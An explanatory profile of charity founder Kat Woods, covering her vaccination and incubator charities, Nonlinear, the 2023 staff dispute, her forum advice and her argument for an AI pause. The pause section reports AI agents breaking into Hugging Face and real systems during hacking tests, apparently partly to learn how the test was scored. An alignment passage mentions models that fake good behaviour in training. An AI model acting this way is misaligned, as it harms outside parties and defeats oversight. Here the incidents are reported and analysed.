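# Kat Woods: work at Nonlinear, writing on AI safety and advocacy for a pause

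## What did Kat Woods do before and at Nonlinear?

Kat Woods is a charity founder and writer who works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. She co-founded a vaccination charity in India and then an incubator for new charities. In 2021 she co-founded Nonlinear, a small organisation that set out to find and fund neglected AI safety projects. More recently she has become a prolific advocate of an AI pause. This is a halt, usually proposed as an international one, to building more capable AI models until developers can make them safely.

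Most of Woods's career took place within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members work mainly on global health, animal welfare and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many think advanced AI is the largest such risk. AI safety, the work of keeping AI from causing great harm, includes technical research, policy and advocacy. People in the movement debate these subjects on two sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong, where most of Woods's longer pieces appeared. Readers' votes on these sites give posts and authors a score called karma.

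### Vaccination reminders and a charity incubator

Woods and Joey Savoie started Charity Science Health in July 2016 as an offshoot of Charity Science, an earlier group that Woods had co-founded. The charity worked on a deadly problem in India, where many children begin their vaccinations but never finish them. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Varsha Venugopal on using gossip to help vaccinate every child in India*, Venugopal, who co-founded the charity that later absorbed the programme, said that roughly 26 million children are born in India each year. About seven million of them, she said, get the birth dose and at least one other vaccine and then drop off. Their parents mostly trust vaccines but forget the appointment or can't take a day off work for it.

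Charity Science Health collected parents' phone numbers and texted them a week before each vaccination was due and again the day before. It expected to spend 25 to 50 cents per child enrolled, so even a small rise in vaccination rates could save lives cheaply.

GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, backed the idea early through its Incubation Grants, which are meant to develop future top charities. It recommended $200,000 in 2016 for the first year of work, and GiveWell (2017) described a further grant of $357,543 for the second. GiveWell then roughly estimated that the programme would do about as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, a top charity that supplies bed nets. But it was highly uncertain about the inputs to this estimate, and gave the new charity only a 15% chance of becoming a top charity by the end of 2019.

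The team struggled to get enough phone numbers. It considered buying lists, putting its own staff in hospitals, and working through other charities or state governments. By early 2019 it had agreements with five hospitals, and most enrolments came from surveyors going door to door. The shortage also delayed the randomised trial that GiveWell wanted, because a trial able to detect a rise of three to five percentage points needed at least 50,000 numbers.

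GiveWell ended its support for the charity in May 2019. GiveWell (2019) reasoned that getting the charity through a trial would require a lot of money and staff time, and that the estimated benefit per dollar was moderately lower than that of the top charities it had recently funded. It also saw no standout operational success. GiveWell had supported the earlier grants partly because it thought well of the two founders, and both had by then moved on to a new project. On GiveWell's recommendation, the charity received an exit grant of $214,425, enough to run a reduced programme until May 2020 while it looked for other donors.

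The best evidence on whether the reminders work comes from other people's trials. In 2019 Charity Science Health pooled nine randomised trials and found that text reminders raised the share of children who complete the immunisation schedule by 7.4 percentage points. The figure fell to 3.2 points after the team reduced the reported effects to be conservative. GiveWell's best guess, in *Suvita* (2024), is lower again at about two points.

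The Foresight Institute, which hosted one of Woods's talks, says in its speaker biography that Charity Science Health "helped vaccinate 200,000+ children in India", and the podcast Clearer Thinking used the same words in July 2024. The figure is most likely a count of children whose parents received reminders. Most of those children would have been vaccinated anyway, since 70 to 75% of infants complete the schedule in the two states where the successor charity mainly works. If 200,000 families got the messages and the effect was between 2 and 7.4 percentage points, the programme added about 4,000 to 15,000 fully vaccinated children. That would still be a good result for a small charity, but it is a different claim from having helped vaccinate 200,000. The biographies also mention that GiveWell once rated the programme close to the Against Malaria Foundation, which is accurate for 2017 but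 leaves out the 2019 decision.

The programme continued after Charity Science Health merged in 2020 with Suvita, a younger charity that sends similar reminders and also recruits well-connected villagers to tell others about vaccination. GiveWell returned in April 2023 with a three-year grant of about $3.3 million, partly to expand the text messages from seven districts of Maharashtra to all 36. It estimated that the whole grant was 23 times as cost-effective as handing out cash. Suvita was still sending reminders in 2026, according to Giving What We Can's donor profile, *Suvita*. Woods deserves some credit for the programme's early, awkward years, but other people scaled it up and formed the state government partnership that finally solved the problem of phone numbers.

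Suvita itself came out of Charity Entrepreneurship, the project that had drawn the founders away. Woods also co-founded this incubator, which researches promising ideas for charities in poverty and animal welfare, recruits people to start them and pairs them up as co-founders. According to Ben Pace's *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023), Woods was at Charity Science from 2013 to 2019 and then spent a year at Charity Entrepreneurship, so she left around 2020. The Foresight Institute biography gives the number of charities launched as 18, including Fortify Health and the Fish Welfare Initiative, and Clearer Thinking put the total at "dozens" by 2024. The incubator kept running after Woods left, so a growing share of that total is the work of those who stayed.

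### The plan for Nonlinear

Woods announced Nonlinear on the EA Forum on 18 March 2021, in *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*. Her co-founder was Emerson Spartz, an internet entrepreneur who had founded the fan site MuggleNet and the digital media company Dose. The plan was to apply Charity Entrepreneurship's approach to AI safety. A team of analysts would collect as many ideas as possible, score them in a spreadsheet, look for reasons to reject them, and then get the remaining ideas implemented.

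A foundation normally chooses among the projects that apply to it, so a programme officer's good idea goes unfunded if nobody is working on it. Woods proposed an unusual way round this, using requests for proposals, in which a funder describes the project it wants and offers to pay whoever can best carry it out. Her example was an offer of up to $200,000. Teams would apply with a plan, a track record and a budget; Nonlinear would interview the strongest, pick one, and check in perhaps once a month or once a year. The idea is sensible and already common in the wider charity sector, but it depends heavily on the funder's judgement, since nobody outside has shown enough faith in the project to start it.

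Commenters challenged that point. One wrote that neither founder had a background in technical AI safety research and asked why anyone should expect Nonlinear to rank interventions well. Woods replied that Nonlinear did not intend to do technical work. It would begin by asking existing safety organisations which ideas they wanted carried out, and it was assembling a board of machine learning experts. She suggested finding personal assistants for leading safety researchers as an example of a non-technical project. This answers part of the objection, since hiring an assistant doesn't require an understanding of neural networks, but Nonlinear would still rely on its advisers to judge which researchers were worth the money.

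Another commenter worried about reputation, since a group that came across as naive or slapdash could harm other people working on the same risks. Woods replied that she had lost sleep over the fear of doing more harm than good. The year before, she had dropped a project because some experts were worried about it, even though their arguments had not convinced her. "We intend to have a similar mindset moving forwards," she wrote, adding that no project would ever have everyone's approval. This is a fairly demanding standard, because Woods would have to give weight to experienced people's doubts even when she disagrees with them. It applies to publicity at least as much as to grants.

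### What Nonlinear did

Nonlinear soon drifted from this plan. It dropped "Fund" from its name because the founders wanted to launch projects as well as pay for them, and it switched its focus back and forth between AI safety and existential risk in general. *Practically A Book Review*, a piece in the newsletter Thing of Things that was linked on the EA Forum in January 2024, described Nonlinear's work as "a bunch of small projects", which seems fair. Its January 2022 offer to fund someone to start a hiring agency for EA organisations was probably closest to the original plan. Nonlinear also ran an incubator, but according to Pace only one person went through it.

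The best-documented programme is the Nonlinear Library, which Woods introduced in October 2021. It used text-to-speech software to turn posts from the EA Forum, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum into podcast episodes. It published thousands of episodes and stopped in the autumn of 2024, after the forums had set up their own audio channels. In the closing notice, Nonlinear cited a lack of "counterfactual impact", meaning that listeners would now get the same thing without the Library. Few organisations shut down a working product for that reason, and Nonlinear deserves credit for doing so. It is much harder to establish what difference the episodes made to anyone's work than how many there were.

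The Nonlinear Support Fund helped people who worked full-time on long-term risks pay for services such as training, and most of those earning under $100,000 a year could expect to qualify. Nonlinear Emergency Funding followed on 13 November 2022, two days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. FTX's founders had financed the Future Fund, a large donor to EA projects, and many grantees lost money they had counted on. Nonlinear offered them small bridging grants. The speed was useful because people in that position needed rent money within weeks. It is unclear how many people either fund helped, or with how much.

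The Nonlinear Network let people with safety projects apply to more than 30 funders through one application. Previously, they had to apply to each funder separately, and smaller donors often never heard of their projects. Woods, Emerson Spartz and his brother Drew launched the Network on 12 April 2023 in a post listed on the LessWrong author page KatWoods. In a talk at the Foresight Institute, Woods discussed its first funding round, which the institute's summary describes as a success without giving amounts. She also described plans for quadratic funding, which divides a pool of matching funds so that a project with many small donors gets more than a project with one large donor.

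When Nonlinear launched, a single donor was paying for everything, and Pace later wrote that Spartz mainly financed the organisation out of personal wealth. Outside money arrived in 2022. The EA Forum's page on Nonlinear lists nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme for work on existential risk; $250,000 from the Future Fund; and $15,000 from Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation. A budget of this size would support a few staff and modest grantmaking, but was never enough for regular requests for proposals at $200,000 each.

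### The accusations of 2023

On 7 September 2023 Pace published the results of an inquiry into how Nonlinear had treated its staff. Pace had managed a shared office in the same community, heard complaints when Woods applied to visit, and then spent 100 to 200 hours on interviews and documents. The main witnesses were two former workers, "Alice" and "Chloe", who had lived and travelled with the founders. They accused Nonlinear of paying them about $1,000 a month without legally employing them, and leaving them isolated and dependent on the founders. They also said they feared retaliation if they spoke out. Pace believed them on the main points and held Woods and Spartz significantly responsible. He warned readers that he had gone looking for negative information. He also promised each worker $5,000 of his own money.

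The founders rejected most of this in their reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, on 12 December 2023. They wrote that the $1,000 was a stipend on top of room, board and travel, in a package worth about $70,000, that Chloe had a written contract, and that Alice had later set her own pay. In response to the claim of isolation, they wrote that Alice had lived or worked apart from them for two of her four months, and that Chloe's partner had stayed with the group for two of her five months. They had asked Pace for a week to assemble their evidence, and he published without looking at it. Pace had put the concerns to them in a three-hour call and sent them a written summary of their answers, to which Spartz replied "Good summary!"

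Both sides accept that the workers initially got a stipend plus expenses, and Pace wrote that Alice did not claim Nonlinear had failed to pay her. Both also accept that after Alice left, Woods sent her a warning. In Nonlinear's paraphrase, Woods would defend herself if Alice kept attacking her, and the truth would end Alice's career. Pace called this intimidation, and the founders called it fair notice to someone spreading falsehoods. The two sides still dispute whether Alice's accounts were accurate and how free the two workers were in practice to leave or complain.

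A week after the founders' reply, the writer TracingWoodgrains criticized the inquiry in "Effective Aspersions: How the Nonlinear Investigation Went Wrong". The post has 346 karma on the EA Forum, compared with 151 for the reply and 432 for Pace's original post. Another commenter noted in *Why include Drew?* that Pace's method could have filtered out both bad and good news about Nonlinear, since he had reason to drop stories with little evidence.

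### Since the dispute

Woods stayed on at Nonlinear, and Clearer Thinking introduced her in July 2024 as the person who runs it. In a later comment, she described its outreach as aimed at people who work in machine learning, which is quite different from offering grants and requests for proposals. Spartz's forum profile calls Nonlinear "an x-risk incubator" (x-risk is short for existential risk). It is unclear whether Nonlinear still incubates or funds anything in 2026. Woods kept writing for LessWrong into the autumn of 2025, on subjects from alcohol to starting AI safety companies, while her public work turned towards mass advocacy on social media. By May 2026 her EA Forum profile showed 50 posts, 5,207 karma and a pause symbol next to her name.

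## What do Woods's forum posts advise, and how sound is the advice?

Many of Woods's forum posts give practical advice, such as how to choose a charity to found or how to stop feeling like a fraud at work. Fewer posts discuss AI risk and how to react to warnings about it. The advice on founding is the strongest because Woods has founded several organizations, but it works less well in AI safety than in global health.

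### Choosing what to found

Woods's main tool is the spreadsheet method, the basis of the original plan for Nonlinear. She divided it into five steps in *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*:

1. List as many ideas as possible, one to a row.
2. Pick the criteria that matter most, such as cost-effectiveness or indirect benefits, and give each a column.
3. Research every idea and fill in the columns.
4. Try to kill each idea by looking for evidence against it, or for a single fact that rules it out.
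5. Compare the survivors and plan how to get the best ones done.

Here is an invented example. A founder scores three ideas from 1 to 10 on three criteria.

| Idea (invented) | Cost-effectiveness | Indirect benefits | Ease of execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for finding flaws in AI models | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| Translation of an AI safety course | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| Briefings for legislators' staff | 7 | 8 | 3 | 18 |

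The prize leads at first, but the founder drops it in step four after learning that the large AI companies already pay for such reports. The translation then beats the briefings by 19 to 18. If the founder counts cost-effectiveness twice, the briefings win by 25 to 24. The founder can't tell from the spreadsheet which weighting is right, so a gap this small is a reason to do more research.

The top idea on a long list is probably overrated. Suppose thirty ideas are equally good and the founder's scores are typically off by about one point in either direction. The highest score will then be about two points too high by luck. Step four is therefore more important than it looks, because it is the most likely to expose a lucky score.

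The method also needs decent information to fill the columns. A founder in global health can look up trials of text reminders or bed nets, but AI safety has few comparable results, so most scores are guesses. Using the method still makes people compare their options and look for objections, which is probably most of its value, but the totals are much less trustworthy.

### Four mistakes

Woods returned to the subject in August 2025 with *The most common mistakes people make starting EA orgs*, based on her coaching of AI safety founders. The first mistake is settling on an idea too early. When founders ask Woods whether their idea is good, she asks what they are comparing it with, and often the only alternative is staying in their current job or degree. She tells them to spend one to eight weeks producing at least 30 ideas, compare them systematically, and then show the top ten to well-informed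 people who share their values. This is sensible, because a few weeks is short compared with the two years or more that Woods thinks an organisation needs to accomplish much.

The second mistake is doing the work yourself. Woods thinks founders should build a team to do it, so they mainly need to learn how to hire. She says managers don't need to know how to do the jobs they manage, and points out that the founders of big technology companies aren't better at human resources than their staff. That's true, but those founders can afford experienced managers and can replace a bad one. A new AI safety group with money for two people has to get both hires right, and a founder who can't judge research will struggle to tell a good researcher from one who is merely confident. The advice works better for bookkeeping or web design than for the organisation's central work.

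Woods's third complaint is that people in EA know a lot but neglect business skills. She recommends business books despite their padding and jargon. Her main example is the founder of an AI safety YouTube channel who read a book a day for years and whose channel now gets more views than almost all others on the subject. This single case doesn't show that the books caused the channel's success.

The fourth mistake is ignoring personal fit. Woods used to choose projects entirely for their impact, and burned out more than once. She now suggests that founders pick the most enjoyable of the highest-impact ideas, pick the highest-impact idea among those likely to bring a happiness of at least 8 out of 10, or take the best idea and delegate the unpleasant parts. These rules can lead to different choices, and Woods admits that nobody knows how much of the work a founder has to enjoy. The general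 advice is still sound, since a project that looks slightly worse but lasts five years will often achieve more than one its founder abandons after a year.

All this comes from one coach's impressions. Woods doesn't report how many founders she coached or whether those who followed the advice did better.

### Should a safety organisation sell something?

People who use Woods's career advice service often ask whether to start a company instead of a charity. In *Should you start a for profit AI safety org* (August 2025), she says they can, but should try starting a charity first. She separates the direction of an organisation's work from its speed. A company can raise far more money and so move faster, but its customers mostly want their own problems solved, which can pull it away from reducing AI risk. A charity has to please funders, who usually want to improve the world too, so Woods thinks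 its incentives are only slightly distorted. If the few funders able to pay for expensive research all say no, a company may be the only option left.

Dave Orr, who has long experience with charity boards and funders, objected in the comments that charities get very little feedback. They can spend years on work that sounds good to donors and changes nothing, whereas a company soon finds out whether anyone wants its product. Woods replied that sales show whether a product helps customers, not whether it makes AI safer. Orr then gave the example of evaluations, which test what an AI model can or will do, and said that even an excellent one achieves nothing if no AI company adopts it. Woods conceded that profit and impact are more closely linked in some businesses than in others, but added that many evaluations may have nothing to do with the largest risks. She also said that the typical for-profit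 in the field probably makes it slightly more likely that AI kills everyone, while the typical charity merely does nothing.

Neither of them offers data for claims about the typical organisation. The strongest evidence for Woods's view is probably OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, added a for-profit arm in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a 2026 post that quotes Woods and takes the other side, lists OpenAI among the counter-arguments. It argues that companies invest in safety when lawsuits and fines make danger expensive, as happened with cybersecurity. It also points out that charities are fragile when they depend on a few donors, as the collapse of FTX showed. *AI safety needs startups* adds that there are too few examples of safety companies drifting from their purpose to call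 it a structural flaw, though it accepts that Anthropic, which began as a safety company, is now speeding up AI development.

Whether Woods's rule holds depends on what the customer is buying. Selling an AI company a tool that makes its models harder to steal is nearly the same as improving safety, but selling it a filter that stops a chatbot from swearing is almost no evidence of a lower extinction risk. The rule is a reasonable default for research and policy work, which have few natural customers, but it is too pessimistic for security and some kinds of testing.

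### Confidence practice

In February 2023 Woods published a method for curing impostor syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud despite evidence of competence. It adapts loving-kindness meditation, in which people call up warmth towards someone. They start with an easy "seed", such as a pet or close friend, and hold the feeling while turning attention to someone harder. If it fades, they return to the seed. Woods recommends directing this warmth at yourself for an hour a day for a week, then doing the same with confidence for an hour a day for two weeks.

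The spreadsheet lists the things a person feels insecure about, from their to-do list to embarrassing memories. The person scores each item on how easy it would be to change and how much the change would matter, then starts with the items that matter most. For confidence, Woods suggests seeds such as music or a friend you respect despite their obvious flaws. She advises against using the technique on probability estimates, because it would probably make them worse.

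Woods wrote that her confidence rose from about 3 out of 10 to 9 during the practice, and later settled at around 7.5. To find out whether it worked for others, she announced a free three-week class for 5 to 15 people. Participants would fill in questionnaires and had a 50% chance of being assigned to a control group, which would avoid the techniques for three weeks. She acknowledged that the study was simple and not rigorous.

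In a later comment Woods reported "a huge effect (d=1.3 on confidence scores!)". The statistic d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.3 means the average person who took the class scored higher than about 90% of the comparison group.

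Woods promised a fuller write-up, but none appears among the posts up to September 2025 on her LessWrong author page. It is unclear how many people finished the class, or whether the 1.3 compares them with the control group or with themselves before the class. A before-and-after figure couldn't show that the practice worked, because people tend to sign up when their confidence is unusually low, and some would recover anyway. When researchers coached software engineers for the same problem, the engineers who got no coaching improved too. People who weren't benefiting from Woods's class may also have dropped out.

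A comparison with the planned control group would be much better evidence, but still imprecise. With ten people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 (a small effect) to 2.3 (a very large one). People in the class also got a meditation partner and personal help from Woods, which the control group did not, so company and attention could explain part of the gain. The method is worth trying for someone who can spare 21 hours, but Woods has not shown that it is a cure.

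In a December 2022 post, Woods promises thirty reasons to write more, including clearer thinking and self-care. A long list of benefits can't show that writing is a better use of an hour than the alternatives, which is the comparison Woods asks founders to make.

### The boy who cried 5%

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (August 2022) is Woods's best-known piece on risk. A boy warns his village that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf and decide he is an alarmist. Fewer come the second time and none the third, when a wolf eats them all. Woods concludes that people should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe and treat them as only weak evidence against the danger. In the first version, the boy's estimate rose each day. Woods changed it to 5% throughout after a reader pointed out that the rise might suggest only the higher estimates deserved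 attention.

The arithmetic supports her. If the village gets twenty independent warnings and each has a 5% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are false is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance of at least one wolf. But there is also about a three in four chance that the villagers will find nothing on at least nineteen of the twenty trips. If turning out would save them, it is worth doing whenever a wolf would do more than twenty times as much harm as a wasted trip.

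But false alarms are still some evidence against the boy. Suppose the villagers start out thinking it equally likely that his 5% is right and that the true figure is 1%. After two false alarms, they should still give him a 48% chance of being right. After twenty, this should fall to about 30%. If his 5% is right, the chance of an unbroken run of false alarms drops below 5% only when the run reaches 59. Few forecasters of rare disasters build up a record that long, and nobody can check a forecast of human extinction after it comes true.

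Several commenters objected that the boy has no track record and that anyone can name a small probability without much fear of being proved wrong, so the villagers are not simply being stupid. One usefully suggested asking what else should be true if the boy is right. If wolves are close, for example, sheep should already be going missing. For AI, this means judging people who warn of catastrophe partly by what they predicted about smaller and earlier failures.

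The parable fits AI imperfectly in other ways too. If twenty people warn about AI because they all accept the same argument, their warnings are not independent, and the combined risk could stay near 5%. Estimates of the danger also run from negligible to almost certain, as another reader noted, and the parable is a defense only for people who give low ones. Five misses in a row would count against someone who announces a 50% chance of disaster each year, since an accurate forecaster would have a run like that only 3% of the time. Woods also mistakenly lists H1N1 among the diseases that never became a pandemic. The World Health Organization declared it one in June 2009, though it turned out milder than many people feared.

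### Optimism about alignment in 2022

A month after the parable, Amber Dawn Ace wrote up two reasons Woods had for thinking that researchers might be closer than they felt to solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Woods and Ace still called any estimate up to a 95% chance of doom defensible if things continued as they were, and objected only to people who felt sure of failure.

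The first reason is that nobody can predict research well. Two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years off. People often use such stories to argue that very powerful AI could arrive suddenly, and Woods pointed out that a solution to alignment could too. The second reason is that hardly anyone had tried. About 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, up from perhaps five a decade earlier, so slow progress wasn't evidence that the problem was impossible.

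Both points are fair replies to despair, but they are in tension. If alignment needs tens of thousands of researchers for several decades, as the post suggests it might, a solution the following year was very unlikely. And if AI progress and alignment are equally unpredictable, that gives no reason to expect alignment to come first. In the comments, a critic doubted that more people would help, arguing that large groups drift towards conformity and easily measured goals. Woods answered that more researchers would try more approaches, and that 150 was unlikely to be the ideal number.

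Later assessments have kept some of the optimism. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that perhaps 10 to 20% of the work is done and finds language models easier to align than its author once feared, but says the rest is unlikely to be finished in time. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes models that behave well in training in order to fool the training process, and some early ways to reduce this problem. It warns that the hardest parts may still be ahead.

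It is unclear whether Woods still holds the 2022 view. Her 2025 remark about for-profits making extinction more likely is much more pessimistic, and she now campaigns for a pause. Still, someone who thinks alignment needs decades of work can consistently want AI companies to wait until that work is done.

### Reception

LessWrong readers liked the parable, which had 141 karma by October 2025, and people still mentioned it in forum discussions of AI warnings that January. The alignment post had 57 karma and the one on impostor syndrome had 31. The advice on founding organizations did badly there, with 8 karma for the post on for-profits and 2 for the list of mistakes.

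A September 2025 post on eating meat drew the largest response of these posts, with 301 karma and 88 comments. Woods argued that vegan diets are probably unhealthy and that people who hate factory farming can avoid most of the harm by choosing foods such as mussels and beef over chicken and pork. The post prompted a full rebuttal, *Why you shouldn't eat meat if you hate factory farming*. When a reader challenged a claim that creatine supplements raise the IQ only of vegetarians, Woods accepted that they help meat-eaters just as much, but she still suspected that vegan diets leave people short of creatine. Karma mostly reflects how many people are interested in a subject and how much they enjoy the argument, so it is a poor guide to which of these posts gives the best advice.

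## Why does Woods want AI development paused, and does the argument hold?

Woods made her fullest case for a pause in July 2024, in an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the podcast Clearer Thinking. She wants a delay rather than a permanent ban: "I think we should build it when we know how to do it safely." Her argument that AI is dangerous has held up fairly well since then, but her argument that the world could stop building it is weaker, mainly because she says little about how rivals would check on each other.

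The first argument has five steps:

1. AI may soon be smarter than people in every way.
2. Nobody knows how to control something smarter than people.
3. A powerful AI could destroy people out of indifference, as people have destroyed other animals.
4. Few of the goals an AI could have are good for people, and a near miss could be worse than extinction.
5. A pause would give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe.

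In 2024 Woods said that AI scored above 100 on IQ tests and was roughly smarter than half of humanity. IQ is a poor measure of AI because, as Greenberg pointed out, AI was far better than people at some things and much worse at others. Her prediction matters more than the score, and it looks good in 2026. Clark reported in *Import AI 467* that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

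### Minimum viable x-risk

Woods uses the term "minimum viable x-risk" for the least capable AI that could kill everyone. It wouldn't have to be a superintelligence, because a dictator who could run a billion copies of an AI as clever as Einstein, all working together, might already be able to kill everyone. Greenberg asked whether an AI counts if it merely could kill everyone, or only if it might actually do so. Woods said both worried her, and compared the first case to nuclear weapons, which haven't killed everyone but have come close to being used several times.

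The idea helps because it replaces a vague question (is this AI generally intelligent?) with one about what the AI can do. But nobody knows where the threshold is or can safely test for it. In 2024, Woods thought developers were "potentially close" to it. They have since built much stronger models without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that the threshold was further away, though her own parable about the wolf is a reason not to make too much of that.

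Greenberg also worried that stories about AI killing everyone sound like magic. Woods suggested that an AI could hire people, release smallpox, or provoke a nuclear war by faking an attack. Greenberg found hacking the most plausible route, since a model can absorb every manual that no human bothers to read, and the events of 2026 showed that this was a good guess.

### Animals and human feedback

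Woods often argues that an AI with other plans for the planet might treat people the way people treat animals. People are causing a mass extinction, mostly because they want the land that other species live on, and hardly anyone would cancel a construction project to save an ant colony.

Greenberg objected that developers train AI on human feedback, whereas pigs never trained humans. People rate the AI's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Woods replied that Microsoft had failed to stop its Bing chatbot, Sydney, from threatening users. She also pointed out that evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet many use birth control. An AI could likewise seem to share its developers' goals in training and turn out to have different ones.

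Evolution is the better comparison because it resembles training, though developers, unlike evolution, can test a model and retrain it to fix a problem. That only helps when the problem shows up in tests. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence might work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. So we can't infer from the animal analogy how likely indifference is, only how bad it would be.

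The best new evidence comes from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, September 2026) linked those calls to a string of security incidents involving agents. In the best-known one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic (September 2026), in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence to the contrary.

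These incidents support Woods's point about indifference, because the agents harmed outsiders while pursuing a goal, despite all the human feedback in their training. The incidents are weaker evidence that AI would turn on people, since the developers had asked the agents to hack something and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

### Near misses

Woods argues that an AI could have almost any goal and that only a tiny share of possible goals would be good for people. This would be alarming if developers picked goals at random, but they try to train AIs to have good ones, so the danger depends on how far the resulting goals tend to be from the intended ones.

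Woods thinks the worst result could be an AI whose goals are close to the right ones but not the same. An AI that wanted people to click on Facebook ads might keep them alive in terrible conditions, clicking forever. She said it is similarly better to be an ant than a chicken, because what people want from chickens requires them to be alive. In an earlier interview, Sentientism's *An Aligned AGI would end factory farming*, Woods said that she cared most about preventing suffering risks, the risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, and that if AI took over tomorrow, she hoped everyone would simply be dead.

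The Facebook example isn't very convincing. An AI whose only goal was clicks could generate them with software, which would take far fewer resources than keeping billions of people prisoner. A near miss requires a goal that only living people can satisfy. Such goals are rare among all possible goals, but probably less rare among those that developers would aim for, since they want AI to care about people. So the human feedback that makes indifference less likely may make a near miss more likely. That is a reason to wait rather than build a powerful AI with half-finished safety methods, but nobody has a good estimate of the probability.

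### Has the world stopped a technology before?

When Greenberg suggested that slowing AI might be impossible, Woods answered that regulation slows technology all the time. Her examples were human cloning, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

Cloning is the weakest precedent. So few people would pay for it that giving it up cost almost nothing, whereas AI companies expect enormous profits.

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison. Governments had strong reasons to want them, yet only nine countries have them some eighty years after the first bomb. Woods overstated this by saying that the vast majority of countries want them, since most have never tried to build them. Under the main treaty, the five leading powers also kept their bombs while other countries agreed not to build any, whereas an AI pause would require the leaders to stop. The closest parallel is probably the moratorium on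 nuclear tests that began in 1958. It collapsed in 1961, but a treaty banning all except underground tests followed two years later. Each side could detect most of the other's atmospheric tests, which made the agreement much easier to trust.

Without inspections, a country can sign a ban and break it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge programme for years afterwards.

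### Would rivals stop too?

Woods thinks that countries behind in AI can copy inventions but couldn't come up with them on their own. In her view, North Korea built a nuclear bomb because others had worked out how, and would never have invented one itself. If the leading countries paused, she argues, the others would have nothing new to copy.

The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, bears on this claim. If copying explains most of China's progress, an American pause would slow China too. The Next Web reported in "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms..." (September 2026) that three US security agencies had accused the firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters, in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026), quoted an American official as saying that Washington saw distillation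 as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

China is also far more capable than North Korea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Developers that close behind could probably keep advancing on their own, though more slowly. Anthropic considers computing power the most important ingredient, and democracies have a substantial lead in it. So the accusation supports Woods's claim that a pause would slow the laggards, but it doesn't show that a pause would stop them.

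Woods also expects a pause to spread. After Britain abolished slavery at home, it pressed other countries to follow, partly from conviction and partly so that they wouldn't keep an advantage it had given up. She thinks countries that paused AI would have the same motives. But Britain had the world's strongest navy and still took more than half a century to end the Atlantic slave trade.

Woods thinks the main players already agree, since each says it must race only because the others are. She says they just need to sit in a room and say "I'll stop if you stop". Greenberg asked whether they really wanted everyone to stop or just didn't want to fall behind. Woods admitted that they might only be saying what sounds good, and said she would push them to keep their word.

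The answer to Greenberg's question affects whether a pause deal would work. Suppose a government values a joint pause at 4, racing alone at 3, both sides racing at 2, and pausing alone at 0. If it thinks the rival will stop with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pausing is better when *p* is above two thirds, so the deal would work if inspections raised the government's trust above that level. But if the government values racing alone at 5, because it would rather win than share a pause, racing is better whatever *p* is. A deal would then hold only if inspectors could catch cheating fast enough for the rival to start racing again in response.

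The events of September 2026 partly supported Woods. Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Governments were much less willing. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited US House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Chinese experts in the same article saw the American debate as an attempt to contain China. In December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Officials may soften in negotiations, but Woods was wrong to say that governments were already on board.

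She also doesn't say what a country should do if others refuse to pause. For companies, Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety and products, and resume if no others follow. This limits how much a company loses by pausing first, and Woods's plan would be stronger with something like it.

### Limits on computing power

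Woods would leave the details to policymakers, but she suggested forbidding developers from training a model with more computing power than ChatGPT needed. Training a frontier model takes millions of dollars and months of work, so it is fairly easy to detect. She also suggested building a remote off switch into the chips used for training.

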